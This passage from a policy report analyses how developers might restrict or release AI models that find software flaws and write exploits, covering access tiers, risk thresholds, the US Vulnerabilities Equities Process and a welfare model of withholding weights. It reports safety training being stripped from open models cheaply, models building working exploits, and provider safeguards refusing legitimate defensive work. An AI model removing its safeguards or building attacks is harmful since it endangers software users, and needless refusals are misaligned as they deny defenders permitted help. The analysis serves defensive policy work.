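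| Deny by default | Ability that gives small criminal groups the power of a state, or that finds flaws too fast for the normal disclosure system | A few heavily vetted defenders |

The approaches overlap, and no exact score separates them. The committee can also use safeguards to bring a model down a level. Mythos Preview fits "deny by default" fairly well because it found flaws so quickly. Anthropic's later three-level programme for security professionals is closer to managed access.

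Even at the strictest level, the committee is supposed to find some way to help defenders. If it gives the model to nobody, everyone else will be unprepared if a hostile state steals it or builds an equivalent. Small water companies and schools often lack the staff to use a powerful model, so the committee can give it to their suppliers. Or a government or developer could keep the model to itself and test other organisations' defences for them.

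This approach relies on defenders having enough time. According to ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, Microsoft managers told engineers to treat 31 May 2026 as the day the rest of the world would catch up with Mythos Preview. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, and it was finding them faster than Microsoft could patch them. Microsoft is one of the most capable defenders, so a committee that gives less mature organisations the same few weeks should expect them to repair much less.

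### Tiers for open weights

The managed approach is hard to apply to published weights. For these, *Beyond the Binary* offers four outcomes instead of a choice between open and closed:

- The developer publishes the weights for anyone.
- Credentialed researchers may download them after checks, as medical researchers do with the health records in UK Biobank.
- Researchers work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never receive the weights.
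- The developer releases nothing.

Government AI safety institutes would set the danger thresholds and describe how to test for them. They would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure, and possibly with security agencies that hold classified evidence. The developer would then have to show that its model is safe enough for a given outcome. It could do this with a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. Without credible evidence that the developer can control the risks, the committee would choose a more restricted outcome.

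Common thresholds would prevent the problem with DeepSeek's levels among developers that accepted them, because a rival's release would not change the standard. But nobody has set the thresholds yet, and safety institutes in different countries have different priorities. Singapore's institute, for example, has focused more on how people apply AI than on the most advanced models. The intermediate outcomes also cost money to run, and a vetted researcher can still leak a model after downloading it.

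Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort systems by purpose into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier use. A system's ability, its autonomy, the fields it affects, and its use and safety record each indicate a tier, and the highest one applies. A company therefore could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. Weights in the frontier tier would never be public. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama model for under $200, so tests of the original version are a poor guide to how modified copies behave. They want an independent body, such as a national safety institute, to assign the tiers.

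### Stating an acceptable level of risk in advance

Most safety frameworks define what a model must not be able to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that developers also state how much harm they will accept and at what probability. For example, a company might decide that no release may raise the yearly chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

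To use this method, a committee would:

1. Choose the type of harm, the period and the places it covers.
2. Set the highest acceptable probability for each level of harm.
3. Work out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
4. Estimate how capable a model must be before the risk exceeds the limit, and make that its capability threshold.
5. Test each new model against the capability threshold.

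The committee could also estimate the risk of a particular release directly and compare it with the limit. Koessler and colleagues advised against using either comparison as an automatic rule because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Crossing a limit might instead trigger more tests or require the board or a regulator to approve the release.

Other industries already use such limits. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

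Whether a developer could release a model depends heavily on the kind of limit used. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from a dangerous open model, spread over 8.2 billion people, is an annual risk of about 1 in 82,000 per person, which falls in the British middle band. On this measure, the developer could release the model once it had made all reasonable reductions in the risk.

The Dutch nuclear industry has a separate limit for large accidents. The highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is:

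1 in 100,000 ÷ N²

Under the Dutch rule, an accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and the limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold rise in deaths. If a regulator extended the formula to a pandemic that killed 30 million, the limit would be about 1 in a billion billion, whereas Greenblatt expected the release to add more than 1 in 1,000. The rule was not designed for pandemics, but the comparison shows that a limit on each person's risk can permit a release that a limit on disasters would forbid.

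**Whether benefits may raise the limit.** Koessler and colleagues thought that regulators and companies should always count benefits when they set a limit on risk, and that greater benefits justify a looser limit. Other industries commonly ignore benefits once a risk exceeds the unacceptable level, but they took this rule to apply to using a limit, not setting one. Setting the limit first makes it harder for a company to finish a profitable model and then decide that its risks are acceptable.

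The protection is incomplete. Koessler and colleagues also accepted that a company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimates showed to be too loose, because the capability was very useful. The company could therefore bring benefits back into the decision after seeing the estimates.

Benefits are also hard to measure. Shipping regulators, following aviation, used company revenue to estimate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery goes to people who never pay the developer. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts at a meeting agreed developers should consider benefits, but thought better measurements had to come first.

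Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set the limits, since the harm falls largely on people outside the companies. Caputo and colleagues noted that governments have left this political question to the companies. A company that sets its own limit and estimates its own risk can meet the limit by choosing a low estimate. Outside assessors would make this harder, especially if each estimated a single step of an attack without knowing the total.

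### A working precedent: the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has long faced a similar decision about software flaws. An agency that knows of a flaw can tell the software's maker, who can repair it and protect everyone, or keep it secret so that spies, soldiers and police can use it to break into a target's computer. The government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under its charter, published on 15 November 2017 (United States Government, 2017), agencies are to disclose a flaw unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using it.

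The process works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new, non-public flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends disclosing or restricting it.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their specialists have seven business days to discuss the flaw and look for a compromise.
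4. If that fails, the Equities Review Board takes over. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the Defense, Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments and the CIA. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot.
5. An agency that disputes the vote can appeal through the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to inform the maker within seven business days. The board reviews each restricted flaw every year.

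The charter groups the considerations under four headings:

| Heading | Questions the agencies consider |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product, and how much do they rely on it? How severe is the flaw? How likely are attackers to find it? Will the maker produce a patch, and will enough users install it? |
| Intelligence, policing and operations | How valuable is the flaw against important targets? Is there another way to get the same information? Would disclosure reveal secret methods? |
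| Commerce | How would it affect relations with industry if the government's knowledge became public? |
| International relations | How would it affect relations with other countries? |

The agencies also have options between full disclosure and complete secrecy. They can tell users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit their own use of it, or warn allied governments in confidence.

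The government published the charter under pressure. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, critics believed that attackers had exploited flaws the government had withheld, and that officials were using flaws instead of warning software makers about them. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the government had lost control of classified hacking tools, which attackers then used against victims in the United States and abroad. The Open Technology Institute, a civil society group, welcomed the publication in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) but described the process as highly secretive.

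The structure has other weaknesses. The NSA, which uses software flaws to gather intelligence, also runs the secretariat. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can prevent disclosure even if the other agencies favor it. Software makers, hospitals and foreign users have no seat on the board.

AI has weakened the case for keeping flaws secret, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in someone else's search. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026, for this reason, to wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, will make the same cut in stages by January 2028. If 90 days is now too long to expect a flaw to stay private, a yearly review of withheld flaws is much too slow.

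In *After the Flood* (2026), Daniel and Jason Healey called for changes to the process because they expect AI to discover many more flaws. Daniel once oversaw the process as the White House's cybersecurity coordinator. The security company Rapid7 has also called for an update. The clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June, now called Gold Eagle, checks reports of AI-found flaws, removes duplicates and helps software makers repair the flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

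An AI developer could still copy useful parts of the process. The board includes people whose jobs give them opposing interests, the early steps have deadlines, the losing side can appeal, and restrictions come up for review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, has no members from outside the company.

### One capability under two procedures

A hypothetical model finds flaws in the small computers that control pumps in water plants and writes working attacks on them. It has expert skill (level 4), while the best open model is at level 3. The figures below are invented.

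A committee using differential access would probably choose the managed approach. Its goal would be to repair the controllers, so it would approve 60 organisations that make them or provide security for water companies. Small water companies would benefit when their suppliers send out patches.

A second committee uses a risk threshold. It decided last year that no release may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 100 people. It estimates that each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing its access to a criminal, who would then have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out such an attack:

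60 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 6 in 10,000

This is six times the limit. The committee could approve only ten organisations, which would add exactly 1 in 10,000.

But the model also prevents attacks. Suppose the yearly chance of a deadly attack is already 50 in 10,000, and that more organisations with access would find and repair more flaws.

| Yearly chance of a deadly attack, per 10,000 | Nobody has access | 10 organisations | 60 organisations |
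|---|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Removed by repairs | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Added by stolen access | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Resulting risk | 50 | 43 | 36 |
| Added risk within the limit? | Yes | Yes | No |

The public is safest if 60 organisations have access, but the limit does not allow this because it is based only on the harm that the release adds. The second committee could have avoided this by setting a looser limit for models with large defensive benefits. It could also refer the case to its board, as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

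The limit works better if the approved organisations have poor security. Suppose each is ten times as likely to lose its access. Giving the model to 60 of them then adds 60 in 10,000, and the resulting risk rises to 90 in 10,000. Even with ten organisations it is 52, so the public is safest if nobody has access. The committee using differential access would check each applicant's security and might reject some, but the method doesn't limit the total risk, so the committee could approve 60 organisations that each looked acceptable and still make the public less safe.

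A committee could combine the methods by first choosing defenders, then estimating the total risk they add and remove. It would also need to ask who bears the added risk and who benefits from the reduction. For example, the 20 attacks in 10,000 that repairs prevent might mostly have hit towns with modern equipment, while the six that stolen access adds might hit towns with old controllers that nobody can patch.

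### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Voice for outsiders | Published reasons | How it deals with uncertainty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access policies | Can dispute published rules; no vote | Rules, plus a short report on each decision | Monitored trial before wider access | Partly resembles the verification programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Differential access | Outside tests and government feedback; no vote | Not among its steps | Highest skill score counts; repeated assessment | Close to Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access |
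| Tiers for open weights | Safety institutes and specialists set thresholds | Documented test methods | Restrict until there is evidence of safety | DeepSeek's policy has levels, but the company sets them |
| Risk thresholds | Regulators should set limits, possibly after public consultation | Limit set in advance; regulators can demand the estimates | Safety margins; the limit informs the decision | Common in nuclear power and aviation; AI developers mostly use capability thresholds |
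| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Agencies with opposing interests; no software makers or public | Criteria public, individual decisions secret | Yearly review of restricted flaws | US government |

None of these procedures gives a vote to the people who would suffer most from a mistake. Risk thresholds and tiers for open weights come closest, because public bodies would set the standards. But these bodies' influence would be general, and a safety institute that set a threshold might have no say later on a borderline model. A developer could reserve a committee seat for someone responsible only for people who are not its customers. That person would need access to confidential tests and a right of appeal to someone outside the company, or the other members could outvote them.

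Access policies give outsiders the most useful explanation because the developer must say what would change its decision. A security firm that Anthropic turned away could then decide whether to improve its own controls, wait for a better filter or buy another product. Developers may have good reasons to keep test details secret, but those reasons rarely apply to what would change a decision.

The procedures treat uncertainty differently partly because they risk different irreversible mistakes. A government that discloses a software flaw cannot make it secret again, but disclosure usually leads to a repair, so the Vulnerabilities Equities Process favours disclosure. Publishing a model's weights is equally permanent and can give attackers a tool that no single patch will stop. This is a good reason to require more evidence before allowing downloads than before allowing hosted access, as Kembery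 and Reed and *Beyond the Binary* do. Commey's welfare model requires an estimate of how long a restriction delays each kind of attacker and defender, but none of the procedures for AI models requires the committee to make one.

Developers have adopted restricted access much faster than rules about who should get it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to members of its trusted-access programme in April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Both programmes resemble differential access, but the companies chose the members and the terms themselves. OpenAI's safety framework defines how many deaths or how much damage counts as severe harm but gives no acceptable probability of such harm, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk the company is willing to impose on them.

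## A welfare model of withholding and releasing

Commey's welfare model starts from an estimate of how long a restriction delays each group, which those procedures lack. A welfare model adds up a decision's benefits and harms to everyone it affects, including people who will never pay the developer. Commey invented the inputs, so the results cannot settle whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview, but they show which facts matter most to the answer.

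### Three groups and four policies

Commey starts with a developer that has already finished a dual-use model, and divides the people who might use it into three groups:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, who look for a substitute if the developer turns them away.
- Opportunistic attackers, who misuse a model when it is easy to get but rarely find another route.
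- Defenders, meaning the many maintainers and organisations that protect software.

The developer chooses one of four policies.

| Policy | What the developer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the model on its own servers or limits it to approved users | Many defenders go without |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes the weights with safeguards | Other defenders wait, and publication is still permanent |
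| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once with default safeguards | Skilled attackers remove the safeguards, which also hinder honest users |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once with few safeguards | Opportunists can misuse the model freely |

Commey ranks these policies by their effect on society as a whole, not by the developer's profit.

### How fast each group finds a substitute

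Sophisticated attackers and defenders each have a substitute rate, written λ (lambda). The average wait for a substitute is 1 ÷ λ years, so a rate of 2 means an average wait of six months. The chance that someone has found a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. In Commey's baseline, the starting set of inputs, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender 50 per cent.

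An attacker with several routes can use whichever opens first, so the rates add. If a criminal group would wait an average of nine months for a comparable open model (a rate of 1.33 per year) and three years to steal the original (0.33 per year), the combined rate is about 1.67 per year and the average wait falls to just over seven months.

### The welfare sum

Commey takes each year's benefits, subtracts that year's harm, and adds up the years, counting later ones less. Losses that nobody can undo, such as the permanent loss of control over published weights, come off the total. If benefits and harm stay the same every year, the sum is

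W = (b − H) ÷ ρ − I

Here b is the yearly benefit, including privacy, competition and local control; H is the yearly harm; and I is the irreversible loss. The discount rate ρ (rho) sets how much less each year counts than the one before. At Commey's rate of 0.35, a benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86.

Harm has two parts. One is misuse by opportunists. The other depends on the gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities. With safeguarded open weights at baseline, attackers have a head start of 0.05 and gain 1.10 from the model. Defenders gain 0.95, plus 0.55 because many of them take part and know code that a central team does not. The safeguards cost defenders 13 per cent of that:

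0.05 + 1.10 − 0.87 × (0.95 + 0.55) = −0.155

The negative result means defenders are slightly ahead. Attacks still happen, so Commey's damage curve assigns this gap a harm of 0.36 a year, and each further shift in the attackers' favour adds more harm than the last. The full sum for the two open policies follows.

| Baseline figures | Safeguarded open weights | Minimally restricted open weights |
|---|---|---|
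| Yearly benefit | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Yearly harm from the gap | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Yearly harm from opportunists | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Net yearly result | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Net result over all years (÷ 0.35) | −0.73 | −1.44 |
| Irreversible loss | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Welfare | −1.11 | −1.96 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between policies are meaningful. In the model, safeguards make defenders less effective, which lowers welfare by 0.08 a year, and they also forgo 0.06 of benefit. But they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, which raises welfare by 0.38 a year. Removable safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even if every state agency strips them out. If there were hardly any opportunists, the same safeguards would do more harm than good.

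Under controlled access, the yearly harm depends on who has found a substitute. With the baseline inputs, the harm from the gap is 0.12 a year when only defenders have one, about 0.5 when both sides or neither side has one, and 1.24 when only sophisticated attackers do. The last case accounts for 16 per cent of the discounted time but a third of the total harm under controlled access.

### Who gains from restriction and who gains from release

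Commey's first result concerns the time each group spends with a substitute while the developer withholds the model. Measured in discounted years, it is

λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

At baseline, this comes to 2.09 for sophisticated attackers and 1.90 for defenders, which gives attackers an advantage of about two months. Attackers have the advantage if and only if their substitute rate is higher than the defenders'.

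The second result concerns a fixed date. If the developer publishes the weights today, a group gains the ability it would otherwise still lack on that date:

gain = q × e^(−λt)

The variable q is how useful the model is to a group. If q is 1 for every group, sophisticated attackers gain 0.39 from release over one year, defenders gain 0.50, and opportunists, whose substitute rate is close to zero, gain nearly 1.

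Other inputs reverse the first comparison. If attackers wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders wait eight months, release adds 0.82 to the attackers' ability in the first year and 0.22 to the defenders'. Attackers can also gain more when they find substitutes faster than defenders, if the model is much more useful to them. In Commey's example, the model is five times as useful to attackers, who wait six months while defenders wait two years, and attackers still gain slightly more from release, 0.68 against 0.61.

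In a simplified version of the model, the faster attackers can find substitutes for restricted weights, the stronger the case for publishing them, because restriction always delays faster attackers less. There may be a speed above which publishing is better, and this threshold is lower if broad participation makes defenders more productive. No threshold exists if there is enough opportunistic misuse that restriction is better however fast the sophisticated attackers are, or if the benefits are large enough that publishing is better even when those attackers are slow.

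The comparison becomes simplest when a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Restriction can't take that model away, so it helps only by limiting opportunists and avoiding irreversible losses. Safeguarded open weights then do better than controlled access if

extra benefit + harm prevented by defenders − extra misuse > ρ × extra irreversible loss

With the baseline loss of 0.38, the right-hand side is 0.35 × 0.38, or about 0.13 a year.

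### The chance that a defender-first window works

Let τ (tau) be the length of a defender-first window in years. The head start protects people only if defenders finish a repair before attackers find a substitute and before the window ends. Suppose defenders complete repairs at a rate μ (mu). The chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

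Commey's example has slow defenders and fast attackers. Repairs take two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year (τ = 1):

1. 0.5 ÷ 4.5 = 0.111
2. 1 − e^(−4.5) = 0.989
3. 0.111 × 0.989 = 0.110

The window works about 11 per cent of the time, and even with no time limit it would work only one time in nine. The developer could therefore advertise a full year of protection and provide very little.

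In a second illustration, based on a model like Mythos Preview, rivals match the model in nine months on average (λ = 1.33), repairs take six months on average (μ = 2), and the window lasts half a year (τ = 0.5). These three inputs are assumptions, and Anthropic did not promise to publish the weights at any date.

1. 2 ÷ 3.33 = 0.60
2. 1 − e^(−1.67) = 0.81
3. 0.60 × 0.81 = 0.49

Defenders finish repairs within the half-year window, and before attackers get a substitute, about 49 per cent of the time. Attackers get a substitute first in 32 per cent of cases, and in the other 19 per cent neither side has finished when the window closes. Doubling the window to a year raises the defenders' chance of success to 58 per cent. Keeping the half-year window but halving the repair time to three months raises it to 70 per cent. A developer with these numbers would do better to spend money on people who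 write and install patches than on a longer wait.

### The simulation

Commey calculated the welfare of all four policies at baseline, then again for 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. The inputs included the substitute rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the speed of repairs and the size of the irreversible losses.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of settings in which it did best |
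|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3 per cent |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6 per cent |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3 per cent |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8 per cent |

The baseline window lasts 1.72 years. Commey warned against treating this as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows. The window's lead over safeguarded open weights is also small, at 0.045, compared with a typical gap of 0.227 between first and second place across the 2,048 settings. The window does well partly because, in the baseline, selected defenders complete repairs in under five months on average.

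Controlled access did best in only 2.5 per cent of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 per cent in the highest quarter. The benefits of openness had almost as large an effect in the opposite direction, and the share fell from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as they grew. The attackers' substitute rate, which is central to the argument that withholding fails, reduced the share only from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. Safeguarded open weights gained most from defenders' ability to work together, which raised their share from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent.

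Commey also changed how far each input could vary. The narrow ranges stay close to the baseline, and the wide ones include more extreme cases.

| Policy that did best | Narrow ranges | Original ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7 per cent | 18.3 per cent | 32.3 per cent |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5 per cent | 6.8 per cent | 10.6 per cent |
| Either of the other two | 91.8 per cent | 74.9 per cent | 57.1 per cent |

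Controlled access is the best option in four times as large a share of settings with the wide ranges as with the narrow ones. The shares are not probabilities, because Commey spread the settings across ranges chosen by hand, without evidence that any setting is more likely than another. Similarly, if someone tested clothing at temperatures spread evenly from −40 to 40 degrees and found a coat best in 60 per cent of the tests, that would not mean that 60 per cent of days are cold. Adding tests at −60 would raise the figure even if the weather stayed the same.

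A supporter of open weights therefore can't cite 43.6 per cent as the chance that publishing is right. The simulation better supports the weaker claim that each policy is best under some plausible-looking assumptions, and that anyone arguing for one has to defend the inputs they use.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best-measured input is the time until an open model matches a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this lag in hacking ability in July 2026. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

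The estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used to study the July attack. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considered the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them to compare. It also did little to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter.

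Other teams have measured the lag differently. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places its successor, GLM-5.3, on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research based on 291 tasks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score for general ability.

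| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models as a group | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

Raschka's figure grew after the release because nobody had published a better open model since. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. These figures leave out models that laboratories use only internally.

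The lag also depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open model from July, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, the test of Chrome exploits, Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tries, while the leading models did so about 20 times. An attacker who needed a complete browser exploit could not adequately substitute Kimi K3 for a leading model, but one who needed help with an easier task might have been able to.

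GLM-5.3 changed that within weeks. Z.ai released it in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's results on the same test, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. Closed rivals caught up even sooner. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested. AISI dates the jumps in ability of both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview to April.

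Price affects who can use a substitute. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others. In November the testing company Vals found a smaller difference in performance, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives for $2 to $3 an attempt, and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent for $17 to $46. Large open models can still be hard to run privately. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its Kimi K3.

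### Putting the measurements into the model

A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a substitute rate between 1.7 and 3.0, two to three times the rate Commey gave sophisticated attackers. But defenders can use a published model too. In Commey's formulas, applying the middle of AISI's range, 5.5 months, to attackers alone lowers the welfare of controlled access from −1.46 to −1.68. Applying it to defenders as well raises the figure to −1.30. Safeguarded open weights stay at −1.11, which is better than controlled access in both cases, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether ordinary defenders can use the rival's open model.

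*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares public records of software flaws from before and after the launch of Project Glasswing. The project's initial partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed after the launch. Beforehand, they took about 110 days on average to fix flaws that outside researchers reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes reports to software makers. The average is calculated on a logarithmic scale, which gives very slow cases less weight. The partners did not become measurably slower at fixing these flaws after they gained access.

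So an average repair time of six months is a reasonable guess for large companies if their customers install updates fairly quickly, though Mosk could not observe whether they do. Six months is far too short for many volunteer projects, given that by November maintainers had patched few of the flaws Anthropic reported. The chance that a half-year window succeeds depends heavily on these two inputs.

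| Attackers' average wait | Average repair time | Half-year window succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 months | 49 per cent |
| 5 months | 6 months | 40 per cent |
| 9 months | 2 years | 16 per cent |
| 5 months | 2 years | 13 per cent |

GLM-5.3 arrived after less than five months, which makes the second row more realistic than the first for browser exploits, though one release cannot establish an average. Slow repairs reduce the chance much more than fast rivals do.

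### What nobody has measured

Lag is only a rough guide to the waiting times in the welfare model. An attacker might steal a model before an open one appears, or take months to use an open one after downloading it. Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that remain unmeasured:

1. The time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. The time and money that different kinds of defenders need to get one and use it legally.
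3. The time from having a model to having a tested repair in place.
4. The number of attackers whom only an easy public release would enable, and the harm they would do.
5. The extra protection that comes from more defenders taking part, and the relative cost of turning ability into attacks or repairs.
6. How often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay inside the defender's systems.

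Mosk's repair times cover part of the third item, but only for large companies. The refusals Hugging Face met during its investigation are an example of the sixth. The fourth has the most effect on the simulation's result for controlled access and is among the hardest to observe, because people leave no record when the difficulty of getting a model deters them from misusing it.

### Where the model is weakest

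The formula for the window assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first month as in the sixth. Measured lags suggest otherwise, since open models have tended to catch up after several months. Suppose attackers get a substitute exactly five months after the window opens, and repairs still take six months on average. The chance of a repair in time is then 57 per cent, compared with the formula's 40 per cent, because defenders can count on the first five months even though the average wait is the same. The rates may also change. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its estimate from the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

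Commey also treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, whereas an open release gives everybody one on the same day. This matters most for opportunists. In the baseline, controlled access holds their misuse to 4 per cent of the open-release level for ever, which assumes that no rival ever publishes an equally capable model. Once a rival does, opportunists can use that model, so the calculation makes controlled access look better than it is. The controlled-access category is also very broad, covering both Project Glasswing and Claude Fable 5, which reach very different numbers of defenders.

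Commey acknowledges that the benefit assumptions are another weak point. In every setting of the simulation, benefits stay the same or fall from minimally restricted weights to safeguarded weights, then to the window, then to controlled access. Only the size of the differences varies. Anyone who thinks hosted services are more beneficial, because they are cheaper and easier for small organisations to use, would need a different calculation.

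The model leaves out the ways defenders' work can help attackers. When a software maker publishes a patch, the changed code shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open model could turn published patches into working attacks before users had received the update. A window in which many patches are published but few are installed could therefore leave some people less safe for a time.

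Finally, the model represents catastrophe as a single number for expected irreversible loss. A committee that feared a pandemic would have to choose that number before starting, and Greenblatt's estimates show how much such choices can vary. The simulation's discount rate is fixed at 0.35, which reduces any yearly harm five years from now to about 17 per cent of the weight it would have today. Commey intended the irreversible loss to cover lasting damage, so a committee that set it too low would make publishing weights look safer than it is.

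### The release memorandum

Commey proposes that developers write down their estimates in a release memorandum before deciding. The right-hand column below shows how Anthropic could have filled one in for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The entries are invented for illustration and use the assumed nine-month wait for attackers and Commey's baseline rate for defenders.

| What the memorandum states | Possible entry for Mythos Preview |
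|---|---|
| The period the decision covers | One year |
| The groups it affects | State agencies and criminal groups, opportunists, selected partners, other defenders |
| Each group's chance of access by the end of the period | Under restriction: sophisticated attackers 74 per cent, other defenders 50 per cent, opportunists close to zero. After publication: close to 100 per cent for all |
| Evidence that access leads to harm or protection | Exploit tests, share of reported flaws patched, time users take to install updates |
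| What would reopen the decision | New foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, removal of safeguards, or missed targets for repairs |

If the developer chooses a defender-first window, Commey wants it tied to results as well as a date. The results would include tested patches, coverage of the open-source components that other software relies on, and help for organisations that cannot install patches alone. Giving fifty partners access would not count as protection until their patches reached users. The developer would also record when it announced the model, when hosted access began, when the weights became available, and when each group could use them. Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its hosted service, but a small hospital without 64 processors may still be unable to run them.

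The triggers for reopening a decision are the most practical part of the proposal, because a developer can apply them without knowing any of the six missing quantities. GLM-5.3 would have met the first trigger in August. Under such a memorandum, Anthropic would then have had to review its remaining limits on exploit writing and explain whom those limits still delayed. It could have kept them, since opportunists may find it easier to misuse a hosted service than to run a large model themselves. But it would have needed evidence of this, and defenders still waiting for access could have read its reasons.

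## Company interest tests and the harm they leave out

A developer that filled in Commey's release memorandum would have to write down how its decision affects people outside the company. Many business decisions depend on the narrower question of whether a choice serves the company's revenue, competitive position or investors. A developer that applies this company interest test can reach the opposite answer from the same facts, even if it estimates every figure correctly.

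### Profit minus a share of the harm

Commey gives a private laboratory this payoff:

company's payoff = profit − (share of harm it bears × total harm)

The total harm is the yearly harm from the full welfare sum, added up over time. A company bears part of it through lawsuits, lost customers and its own repair costs.

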